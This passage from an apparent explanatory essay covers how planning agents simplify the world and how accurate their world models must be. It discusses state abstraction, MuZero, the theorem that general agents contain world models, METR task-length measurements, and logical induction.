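Nguyen and Ramanujan found that more search can make the decision worse. They invented games in which every position is a win for one side, and varied how often a move other than the best one gives up the win. Suppose each position has two moves, only one of which keeps a win. A winning program that makes the right move is still winning after any reply by the opponent, while one that makes the wrong move is winning after only half the replies. Six half-moves after the reply, however, 67 per cent of the positions that could follow the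 right move are wins, against 66 per cent of those that could follow the wrong one, so a program that averages over many deep positions can hardly distinguish the two moves.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this happens even with a perfect evaluation function if c is large enough. For a search of 1,000 positions, c would have to be above 8,000, which makes the program spread its effort almost evenly over all moves. That limits the theorem's practical importance, but they also found the effect in experiments on a range of such games. In 40 to 50 per cent of the chess positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move changed who was winning. Deeper search still usually helps in real chess, partly because neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, unlike in the artificial games where researchers first found this effect.

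### Merging situations that are nearly alike

State abstraction means treating different situations as one because their differences matter little to the decision. This can greatly reduce the number of situations an agent has to consider, because that number grows exponentially with the number of facts that describe each situation. Twenty yes-or-no facts give 1,048,576 situations, but if ten of the facts are irrelevant, only 1,024 are left.

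*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) calculates how much an agent can lose by sorting situations into groups before it plans. The agent gives each group the average rewards and transition probabilities of its members, then solves this smaller problem. In the real world, it takes whatever action is best for the group that contains its current situation.

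Let each step bring a reward between 0 and 1, and let a reward one step later count γ times as much as one now. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and chooses perfectly afterwards. If no action's value differs by more than ε between members of the same group, the agent loses at most

2ε/(1 − γ)²

The bound combines three effects. Averaging within groups can make the estimated value of an action wrong by up to ε/(1 − γ). The action that looks best can then be worse than the true best action by up to twice that amount, because its value may be overestimated and the true best action's value underestimated. The agent can make this mistake at every step, which multiplies the loss by 1/(1 − γ).

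If γ is 0.9, the highest possible total reward is 10. Merging situations whose values differ by up to 0.01 loses at most 2 points. At a difference of 0.05, the bound reaches 10 and guarantees nothing. If γ is 0.99, the agent plans roughly ten times as far ahead, and the bound guarantees nothing once the difference reaches 0.005. An agent with a longer planning horizon must therefore limit merging to situations with closer values to keep a useful guarantee. These are worst cases, and the actual loss may be far smaller.

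Merging situations that behave alike from one step to the next is riskier than merging them by value. With γ at 0.9 and 1,000 situations, the bound is about 1.8 million times ε, because tiny differences in the chance of reaching each situation can add up. Merging by value avoids this, but an agent that knew all the exact values would already have solved the problem. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as a reason to merge situations that are merely similar, since rough estimates are then enough.

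This helps to explain why both sides of the dispute about chaos can cite pinball. While the ball is bouncing, launches that look identical can lead to different scores, so no safe way of merging them would let a player plan far ahead. But once he has caught the ball on a flipper, he has the same choices however it got there, so he can forget the path it took.

### Planning in bigger steps

A planner can also simplify time by treating a long series of movements as a single action. A traveller plans to "drive to the station" and leaves each turn of the wheel for later. AI researchers call such a multi-step action an option. It consists of a condition for starting, a policy to follow and a condition for stopping. If it takes k steps, its value is

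r + γ^k V

where r is the reward collected on the way, with later rewards discounted, and V is the value of the place where it ends. The planner only has to predict the result and how long it takes.

A robot with five choices at each of twelve steps has about 244 million possible plans. If it instead chooses among five skills that each last four steps, it has only 125. A crude form of this grouping is common in programs that play video games. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), the program MuZero chose an action on every fourth frame of an Atari game and repeated it four times, which cut the number of decisions by three quarters.

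One drawback is that the best plan may not be a combination of the available skills. A robot whose only skills are moving between rooms cannot stop in the corridor to pick up a parcel. An agent that cannot interrupt a skill also loses some feedback control, like the controller that could correct the ball on the ridge only at every third step. Many systems therefore plan in long steps but check often whether to abandon the current one.

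### Modelling only what affects value

Developers usually train a world model to predict what the agent will observe next. This can waste a small model's capacity on details that don't matter for planning. For example, training a delivery robot to predict its next camera image also trains it to predict the pattern on the carpet.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different test. Planners commonly calculate the value of a situation from the values of the situations that could follow it:

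value now = reward + γ × average value of the next situation

Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and ways of valuing situations, if they always give the same result when used to calculate value, even if they differ in every other way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as deliberately misspecified, because it gives the correct value even where it incorrectly predicts what the agent will observe.

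Suppose a van is equally likely to arrive early, which is worth 10, or late, which is worth 0. A model in which it always arrives on time, which is worth 5, describes something that never happens. Yet it gives the correct average of 5, and a planner using it would make the same choices. But if the goal changes so that the customer accepts only early deliveries, arriving on time is worth 0, and the model gives a value of 0 when the true average is still 5.

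Grimm and colleagues proved that the more policies and ways of valuing situations a model has to handle, the fewer models are adequate, until only a perfect description of the environment is left. An environment with 100 situations and 4 actions has 39,600 independent transition probabilities. A model that has to be right for all policies but only ten ways of valuing situations needs to match the environment in about a tenth of that detail. An agent with a single goal can therefore use a much simpler model than an agent with many goals. Consistent with this, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate world model.

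Grimm and colleagues also showed that the model that best fits the observed transitions may not be value equivalent, even when another model of the same size is. Their experiments compared models trained to fit transitions with models trained for value, using data from the same random behaviour in small tasks such as moving between four rooms and catching a falling object. Agents generally performed better with the models trained for value, and in tests that varied model size, the advantage was largest for small models.

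### MuZero

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, is the best-known planner of this kind. Its predecessor AlphaZero searched with the exact rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but MuZero had to learn a model of how each game worked.

1. One neural network turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
2. A second network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
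3. A third network estimates from each hidden state which actions are promising and how well the game will go.
4. Monte Carlo tree search uses these predictions to choose an action. The value estimates replace random rollouts, and the search gives more attention to actions that the third network rates highly.

Training compared the predictions for five steps ahead with what happened and with the results of later searches. A hidden state did not have to contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

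With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the best earlier program in 42 of them. In Go, it kept improving with up to 10 seconds of thought per move, although it had used only about 0.1 seconds in training. In the Atari games, more search helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate for these games.

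In theory, MuZero's training pushes it toward a model that is right about everything relevant to winning. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) showed that a simplified version of MuZero's training error sets an upper limit on how far its model can be from value equivalence. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how close it came in practice. They trained 80 copies on three simple tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout.

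The models were nearly perfect over a step or two, but their errors grew with every further step. They were also less accurate about sequences of actions that the agent rarely took. To test planning with the model alone, He and colleagues removed the guidance towards promising actions, so that the search treated all actions alike, and replaced the value estimates with random rollouts inside the model. The search still worked to some extent on the pole task but failed completely on the other two. Planning with an exact model of the same tasks did much better.

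MuZero's policy thus saves time and also keeps the search among actions for which the model is reliable. The tasks were small, the test was harsh, and the complete agent still gained from planning. But the result matters for the claim that an AI could outmanoeuvre people. A model that works well in familiar play may be wrong about an unfamiliar strategy, and a plan to surprise an opponent is likely to be unfamiliar.

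### When a cruder model predicts better

So far, simplification has looked like a sacrifice made to save computation. With limited data, it can also improve predictions. Statisticians divide the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

Bias is the error that remains no matter how much data a model is fitted to, because the model is too simple. Variance is the error that comes from fitting the model to one limited sample, since a different sample would have produced a somewhat different model. A more detailed model usually has less bias but more variance.

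Suppose individual results scatter around their true average with a variance of 100. Estimating k coefficients by ordinary regression from n cases then adds about 100k/n to the irreducible squared error. A detailed model has ten coefficients and no bias, while a crude one has two coefficients and a squared bias of 10. With 20 cases, the detailed model adds 50 and the crude one adds 20. With 200 cases, the detailed model adds 5 and the crude one adds 11. The detailed model is better above about 80 cases.

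In 1999 the psychologists Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared simple rules with regression on 20 real data sets, using questions such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. One of the rules, take-the-best, uses the most reliable clue that separates the two options and ignores the rest. Regression got 77 per cent of the known cases right and take-the-best 75, but on new cases take-the-best got 71 per cent right and regression 68. Even a rule that just counted the clues on each side got 69 per cent of the new cases right. The comparison slightly favours the simple rules because it leaves out newer kinds of regression that correct for small samples.

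A complicated model can need a surprising amount of data to outperform a simple one. In 2009 the economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared the standard formula for an optimal investment portfolio with the rule of dividing money equally among all the assets. They estimated that with 25 assets, the formula would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to do better than the rule.

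State abstraction reduces random error but introduces bias, because the agent treats different situations alike. If an agent has 1,000 observations spread evenly over 1,000 situations, it has to judge each situation from a single observation. If it merges the situations into ten equal groups, it has 100 observations for each group, and the random error in its averages is a tenth as large. This reduction may outweigh the bias.

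An AI with more data than any person has could use a more detailed model before variance became a problem, so it could predict more than human rules of thumb can. But extra computing power doesn't add data about events with few precedents, such as a new kind of political crisis, so even a sophisticated planner might do best with a rule almost as crude as a person's.

### Learned simulators and language models

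MuZero learned a separate model for each game. Many newer agents learn simulators that predict much more of the world, so one model can serve several tasks. Zhu distinguishes models that predict future images from models that predict only a compressed description of them. An agent can use either kind to plan while it acts. It simulates several courses of action, takes the first step of the best one, and plans again after it sees the result. It can also practise in the simulator beforehand and then act without searching.

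The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, practise inside a learned model of their environment before they act. Dreamer 4, released in September 2025, learned a model of the game Minecraft from recordings of people playing it, then trained by trial and error entirely inside that model. It was tested on finding diamonds in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It was the first agent to find them without any practice in the game itself, but it succeeded in only 0.7 per cent of attempts. It made the iron pickaxe needed to mine diamonds in 29 per cent of attempts. The model was therefore good enough to teach long sequences of useful behaviour, but not to make the whole sequence reliable.

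Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds that a person or an agent can explore. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turned a written description into a moving scene that responded to the user's actions at 24 frames a second. The scene stayed consistent for a few minutes, and the model could reproduce details from about a minute earlier. Google DeepMind reported that the range of actions was limited and that the model had difficulty simulating several independent agents in the same scene. Such a simulator is therefore more useful for practising movement than negotiation.

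Failures in compressed models can be hard to notice. If a network gives every situation the same description, it will always predict the next description correctly, but its predictions will be useless. Zhu discusses methods that prevent this, such as forcing the descriptions to vary. Models that learn from ordinary video have another weakness. Such video is plentiful but doesn't record what anyone was trying to do, so the model averages over whatever the people in the videos did. If most filmed drivers brake at an amber light, the model will predict that the car slows down, but an agent needs to know what would happen if it accelerated.

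Language models can also serve as world models, because their training text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences. In late 2024 Yu Gu and colleagues built a web agent that used a language model this way. The model proposed several possible clicks, described what each would probably lead to, and scored how much closer that would bring the agent to its goal. On a set of web tasks, this raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-4o from about 18 to 24 per cent. An agent that tried the clicks on the actual pages and then went back reached about 26 per cent, so the written predictions captured most of the benefit of looking ahead. They are also safer than real trials, because an agent cannot go back after it has sent an email or bought a plane ticket.

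## How accurate a world model long plans require

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent can behave intelligently without any internal model. He held that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps looking at its surroundings does not need a copy of them. A company he had co-founded began selling Roomba vacuum cleaners in 2002, and the first ones worked much like this. They had no map, so they drove about, turned when they hit something, and eventually covered most of the floor.

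A robot like that can clean a room, but it could not follow an instruction to clean the kitchen, then the hall, and then wait by the front door. Richens and colleagues proved that any agent, whatever its design, must have learned an accurate world model if it can achieve a wide range of such goals. Their theorem also shows how the required accuracy rises with the length of the instructions.

### The theorem

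The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of situations and at least two actions. Each action leads from one situation to another with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees which situation it is in, and some series of actions leads from any situation to any other.

A sub-goal is a situation to reach or an action to take, immediately or later. A goal of depth n is a list of n sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. Goals can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might succeed either by repairing a machine through a fixed series of operations or by finding an engineer and alerting her.

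The agent may make mistakes. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best performance possible in its environment, and the theorem measures this by a failure rate δ:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve a goal at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent would. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. If the best possible agent would succeed only 1 per cent of the time, this agent needs to succeed only 0.9 per cent of the time.

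If an agent meets this standard for all goals up to depth n, then anyone who can observe its choices can work out each probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

### Reading probabilities off choices

The proof gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two ways. Suppose a robot has to try a sticky door 100 times, and each try has a 70 per cent chance of working. If the robot's first move is to the left, it succeeds when the door opens at most r times. If its first move is to the right, it succeeds when the door opens more than r times.

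1. When r is 50, the door will almost certainly open more than r times, so a good robot goes right.
2. When r is 90, it will almost certainly open fewer times than that, so a good robot goes left.
3. The experimenter raises r one step at a time and notes where the robot switches. A perfect robot switches at 70, the median number of openings, which puts the probability at about 70/100.

An imperfect robot may choose the worse option, but only when the two are almost equally likely. With δ at 0.3, it could choose wrongly only when r is 69 or 70, so the experimenter's estimate would still be within about one percentage point. A longer series of tries gives a finer estimate, which is why the error bound shrinks as n grows.

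Nobody has to look inside the robot, and it never has to state a probability. The theorem therefore shows that the agent's policy contains the information, which Brooks could accept, but not that the agent has a separate model that it consults or plans with.

The theorem does conflict with his claim that an agent can do everything by observing and reacting. The agents in the theorem can observe the result of every action and respond in any way, but those that handle long goals must still know the probabilities. The robot can learn from feedback how often the door has opened so far, but it has to choose left or right before the first try.

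The result is also stronger than a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which people often cite as proof that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. Richens and colleagues point out that a controller can satisfy the older theorem by taking the same action in every situation, which requires no knowledge of the world.

### What the bound means in numbers

For a transition that happens half the time, the largest possible errors are as follows.

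| Depth of goals (n) | Error if δ = 0.1 | Error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 |
| 10,001 | 0.0075 | 0.022 |

Goals a hundred times deeper require a model ten times as accurate. The right-hand column describes an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one. If it maintains that rate over 10,001 sub-goals, its model must give the probability to within about two percentage points.

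The bound also implies that an inaccurate world model limits the depth at which an agent is reliable. Suppose an agent cannot learn the probability to within 0.05, perhaps because it has too little data. With δ at 0.1, it cannot meet the standard for every goal once goals are deeper than about n = 223. It may still achieve many goals beyond that depth, but it will get some either-or choices, like the one about the door, badly wrong. Richens and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee general competence at long tasks in a domain that is too hard to model. An agent in such a domain has to keep learning as it acts, and it can learn only as fast as it sees the results of its actions.

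Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 allows an error of 0.0047, almost five times the true probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still be within the bound. An agent that is reliable over a hundred steps may therefore have a world model that leaves out the unlikely accidents that would ruin a plan of ten thousand steps.

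An agent that cares only about the immediate result needs no such model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. A driver can know that the bridge is more likely to be clear than the ring road without knowing whether it is clear on 60 or 80 per cent of mornings. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind makes choices from which no useful bounds on the probabilities can be worked out. This case best fits Brooks's view. An agent with a single long-term goal can also manage with a less accurate model, since the model only has to be value equivalent for that goal.

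Because the requirement that an agent do fairly well on every goal seems unrealistic, Richens and colleagues tested agents that don't meet it. They trained the agents in a small random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound meaningless. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. That error fell at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

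### Unpredictable, hidden and changing worlds

The theorem bears less on the dispute over chaos than it may seem to, because δ compares an agent with the best possible agent, not with certain success. Suppose the goal is to call 20 coin tosses correctly. The best possible agent succeeds about once in a million attempts, and so does any agent that guesses, so its regret is zero. Its model of the coin is also perfect, because the only thing to know is that heads comes up half the time. An agent can therefore have an accurate model and zero regret but still almost always fail. To outmanoeuvre people, it would need to actually succeed, which depends on how much of their behaviour anyone could predict.

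The theorem also assumes that probabilities never change. People learn, so a councillor who has fallen for a trick once is less likely to fall for it again. A model that was accurate last month may therefore be wrong today. The theorem does not cover how quickly an agent must update its model.

Real agents often act partly at random and cannot see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise, the result requires δ to be below one half. An agent that chooses between the two options about the door by tossing a coin succeeds half the time, whatever the door's probability is. No agent can succeed more than 100 per cent of the time, so the coin-tosser always does at least half as well as the best agent without knowing anything about the door.

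The error bound is also looser for randomised agents. At depth 201, with P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, it is 0.079, compared with 0.053 in the original theorem.

The extension to hidden information is more surprising because it covers even an agent that sees nothing. Such an agent can wander at random until it has tried the door as many times as the goal requires. Only its first move, which commits it to one option, requires any knowledge. So the agent must know how often the door opens, even though it never finds out whether it has succeeded.

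Cifuentes notes that the result depends on stating the goals in terms of what actually happens in the world. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be perfect without knowing anything about the door. The result also assumes unlimited time and might fail if slow success counted for less. The extension is therefore weak evidence about a planner that has to act on poor information before a deadline.

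Cifuentes also showed that the probabilities can be inferred from much simpler choices. A perfect agent could be asked to bet on either the door opening ten times in a row or the door staying shut three times in a row. If the door opens 70 per cent of the time, the chances are 2.8 and 2.7 per cent, so the agent bets on the openings. If the first option is changed to eleven openings, it bets on the door staying shut. These two choices are enough to infer that the probability of the door opening is between about 0.698 and 0.712. So an agent needs an accurate model even if it is good only at a fairly narrow set of long goals.

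### How one-step errors add up

The theorem concerns a model of single steps. A planner that simulates many steps without checking them against the world bases each prediction on the last, so errors accumulate. The simulation lemma, which the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in the late 1990s, gives an upper limit on the total error when the model never misstates the probability of any set of next situations by more than some amount ε.

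1. Start the model and the world in the same situation and follow the same policy in both. Their random outcomes can be paired so that both move to the same next situation with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
2. If they have matched so far, the same is true of the next step. They therefore still match after H steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^H.
3. The model's estimate of a plan's chance of success can be wrong by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H, which is never more than Hε.

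When ε is 0.001, an estimate for a 100-step plan is within 10 percentage points of the truth, but when ε is 0.01, it could be wrong by 63 points.

If a plan earns a reward of up to 1 at each of its H steps, an early error can affect all the later rewards. When each step adds an error of up to ε, the predicted total reward can be wrong by up to ε(1 + 2 + … + H), or εH(H + 1)/2, so doubling the length of a plan roughly quadruples the possible error.

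The same arithmetic applies to an agent's actions. If it performs each step correctly 99 per cent of the time and a single mistake ruins the plan, it completes 100 steps 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100) and has an even chance of completing 69. At 99.9 per cent reliability, it has an even chance of completing about 690 steps, so small improvements in reliability can make much longer plans possible.

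These are worst cases, because many errors cancel out or stop mattering. A driver who wrongly expects one traffic light to be green is often back on schedule after the next red one.

At depth 101 and δ = 0.1, the theorem allows an error of 0.075 in a single step. For a model with errors that large, the lemma guarantees only a 0.04 per cent chance of matching the world over 100 steps. An agent can therefore be good at long tasks without being able to simulate them from beginning to end. It needs to know fairly accurately what each action does, and it can observe the rest as it goes along.

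### Checking and replanning

An agent that notices its mistakes can do far better than 37 per cent. Suppose a check after each step catches nine mistakes in ten, and the agent can then repeat the step. The chance that a step ends correctly rises to

0.99 / (1 − 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.999

and the agent completes all 100 steps 90 per cent of the time. It has to repeat less than one step in a hundred, so the improvement takes little extra work apart from the checks themselves.

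Some steps can't be retried. If ten of the hundred steps are irreversible, like sending an email, the chance of completing the plan falls from 90 to 83 per cent.

Repeating a step also fails if the mistake comes from a wrong model, because the agent will make the same mistake again. Suppose each step has a 1 per cent chance of being one the agent always gets wrong. A plan of 100 steps then has only a 37 per cent chance of containing no such step, however often the agent retries. To get past one, the agent has to find another route. If it notices 90 per cent of these steps and finds a way round 80 per cent of those it notices, it completes the plan 76 per cent of the time.

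Checks help most with random errors that the agent can see and undo. They help less when the agent's world model is wrong or when a result appears only at the end of the plan.

### How long a task AI agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has tracked the length of the tasks they can complete. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people with relevant expertise typically take to complete tasks that an AI completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Unlike the planning horizon, which is how far ahead an agent looks, this measure describes how hard a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, and that a program can check the results.

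Time horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others.

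In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

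Many of agents' failures seem to come from lacking something the task requires, such as a skill or a piece of knowledge, rather than from random slips at a constant rate. Simply trying again would not help with such failures. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If every run were an independent coin toss, only about 3 per cent of tasks would give the same result all six times, not two-thirds.

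Agents do worse where success is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. In both cases the agent has no automatic test to show when it should go back and correct a step.

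Results from inside AI companies are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how its coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without human help, the agents complete 46 per cent of tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on inference (running a trained model).

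Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's measure greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. His numbers imply internal figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

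Part of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete. If a quarter of a company's research tasks are impossible, no agent can reach 80 per cent, and one that completes 46 per cent has a δ of about 0.39 instead of 0.54. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a person has completed most of them, so its success rates are closer to a measure of regret. But impossible tasks would not explain why the agents do so much better at monitoring training runs than at difficult programming. Naam seems right that a time horizon measured on one kind of work does not apply to another.

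None of these figures can be converted into the theorem's n, because human working time is not a count of steps. Working time also tracks difficulty unevenly. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR also does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, whereas the theorem's proof relies on repeating one small test many times.

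Still, today's agents resemble the ones in Richens and colleagues' experiment, which failed completely at some goals but did well on average and had learned a good model of their small world. Success at week-long programming tasks is evidence that AI systems have a fairly accurate model of how software behaves. It is much weaker evidence about their models of people, because people change their minds and an interaction with them cannot be reset and rerun after a mistake.

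## Reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner

The theorems about world models treat the agent and its environment as separate things that exchange observations and actions, but a real planner is part of the world it plans for. A robot that tests a sticky door runs on a battery, computes with chips that can overheat, and may share the building with other robots that run the same program.

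*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary players. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. That world is too big to hold in her head and may contain others like her. She is made of the same material as everything else in it, so her own actions can damage or improve her. AIXI is a good theory of how Alexei works, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that there is no comparable theory for Emmy, the embedded agent.

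### Why a complete model cannot fit

Suppose a computer has a trillion bits of memory. Unless the contents are repetitive, an exact record of them also takes a trillion bits. A complete model of the computer would therefore fill its memory, leaving no room to model the rest of the world. Adding memory doesn't help, because the model would then have to include the added memory too.

A model can also change the thing it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map the final route of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route, so no map can be accurate, however much the mapmaker knows. Agents that predict one another can face the same problem. Even AIXI does not solve it. A world that contains a second AIXI is not computable, so it is missing from the first one's list of possible worlds, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*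 points out.

An agent can also have trouble reasoning about its own choices. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for proofs about what each choice would lead to, and takes the five if it can prove that doing so pays more. Otherwise it takes the ten. This procedure can fail because in logic a false statement implies anything, so "if I take the ten, I get nothing" counts as true whenever the agent does not take the ten.

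Suppose the agent finds a proof that taking the five pays $5 and taking the ten pays nothing. It then takes the five, which makes both halves of the statement true. This reasoning is circular, but it yields a real proof because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then by the theorem it can prove the statement itself. More computation therefore leads to a worse decision here, because an agent that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the $5, while one that gives up early will take the $10.

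Planners such as chess programs avoid the puzzle by feeding each possible move into a model as if someone outside had chosen it. This works well as long as nothing else in the world depends on how the planner makes its choices.

### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

AIXI learns by Bayesian updating, which shifts weight between the possible worlds on a list. Emmy can't store a complete description of even one world, so every entry on her list is wrong in some way.

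An agent whose hypotheses are all false can still predict nearly as well as the best of them. If she starts with 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, her total log loss never exceeds that of the best one by more than log₂1,000, or about 10 bits, however long she goes on predicting. Her beliefs about which hypothesis is true are less dependable. Suppose she thinks that a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, when the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of "60 per cent" by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 100 tosses, heads will typically be ahead or behind by about ten, which makes her 98 per cent sure of one of the two false hypotheses. Sooner or later the lead will reverse and she will become just as sure of the other, and these reversals will continue for as long as the coin is tossed.

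An embedded agent can predict nearly as well as its best hypothesis even when its confidence in that hypothesis means very little. Demski and Garrabrant add that the known guarantees about the agent's *actions* still require the true world to be among its hypotheses.

People cope by using several rough models at once. They think about tables and chairs most of the time and about wood fibres or molecules when they need to. Demski and Garrabrant consider it an open problem how an agent should move between these levels, and how it should tell whether a mismatch between two models is harmless or a sign that one of them needs revision.

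### The probability of a digit of pi

An agent can also know exactly how something works and still be unable to say what it will do. The definition of π, for example, determines its 10^100th decimal digit, but calculating that digit is far beyond the ability of any computer. A sensible person would give a probability of 10 per cent to the claim that it is a 7.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer. It requires a reasoner to be certain of every logical truth, and to consider a statement at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so the probability that it is a 7 must be 1. Otherwise the probability must be 0. A reasoner who follows these rules perfectly must already know all the consequences of what she knows.

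*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) distinguishes this logical uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty with the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because its input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, which we can resolve only by looking at the coin. Or we may know the input but not have had time to work through the program, in which case thinking is enough. A chess program has this second kind of uncertainty whenever it scores a position it has no time to search.

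The usual defence of probability theory is that anyone who breaks its rules will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A reasoner with limited computing power cannot always avoid such bets. For example, someone who has computed a digit of pi can make a certain profit from someone who still gives that digit a probability of 10 per cent. A limited reasoner could instead assign rough probabilities to mathematical statements and update them on each new proof. But no computable set of probabilities fits all the consequences of a rich enough theory, so every starting point is wrong, and the beliefs can swing back and forth instead of settling.

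### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the betting standard so that a computer can meet it. They imagine a stock market in mathematical statements.

1. Each day the market sets a price for every statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents stands for a probability of 10 per cent.
2. Traders, which are computer programs, see the prices and buy or sell. On day n, a trader may compute for a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
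3. A slow theorem prover publishes new proofs each day, which gradually rule out some of the ways the shares could pay.

A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover publishes the proof on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day forever. A logical inductor is a market that no trader with limited computing time can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that the exact limit on computing time is not crucial. A stricter limit gives a market that runs faster but detects fewer patterns.

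Traders can improve the prices without understanding the statements. If a statement costs 40 cents and its negation 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of receiving a dollar, whatever the statement is about.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can produce such prices. Each day, the algorithm adds one trader from a list of all the permitted traders. It limits each trader's budget, gives less weight to those further down the list, and looks for prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing. For example, suppose one trader buys 10 × (0.70 − p) shares of a statement at a price of p dollars, and another buys 5 × (0.40 − p), where a negative number means selling. At 60 cents, the first buys one share and the second sells one, so the trades cancel out and 60 cents becomes the price.

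The traders' orders have to change smoothly with the price, because otherwise there might be no price at which they balance. Suppose a statement is true only if its own price today is below 50 cents. If traders bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other, no price would balance their orders. If their orders change smoothly, there is a price close to 50 cents at which they neither buy nor sell. This lets a logical inductor have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, which an embedded agent needs.

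### What the market learns, and when

The prices eventually settle at values that obey all the laws of probability. The more interesting guarantees are about statements that nobody has proved yet.

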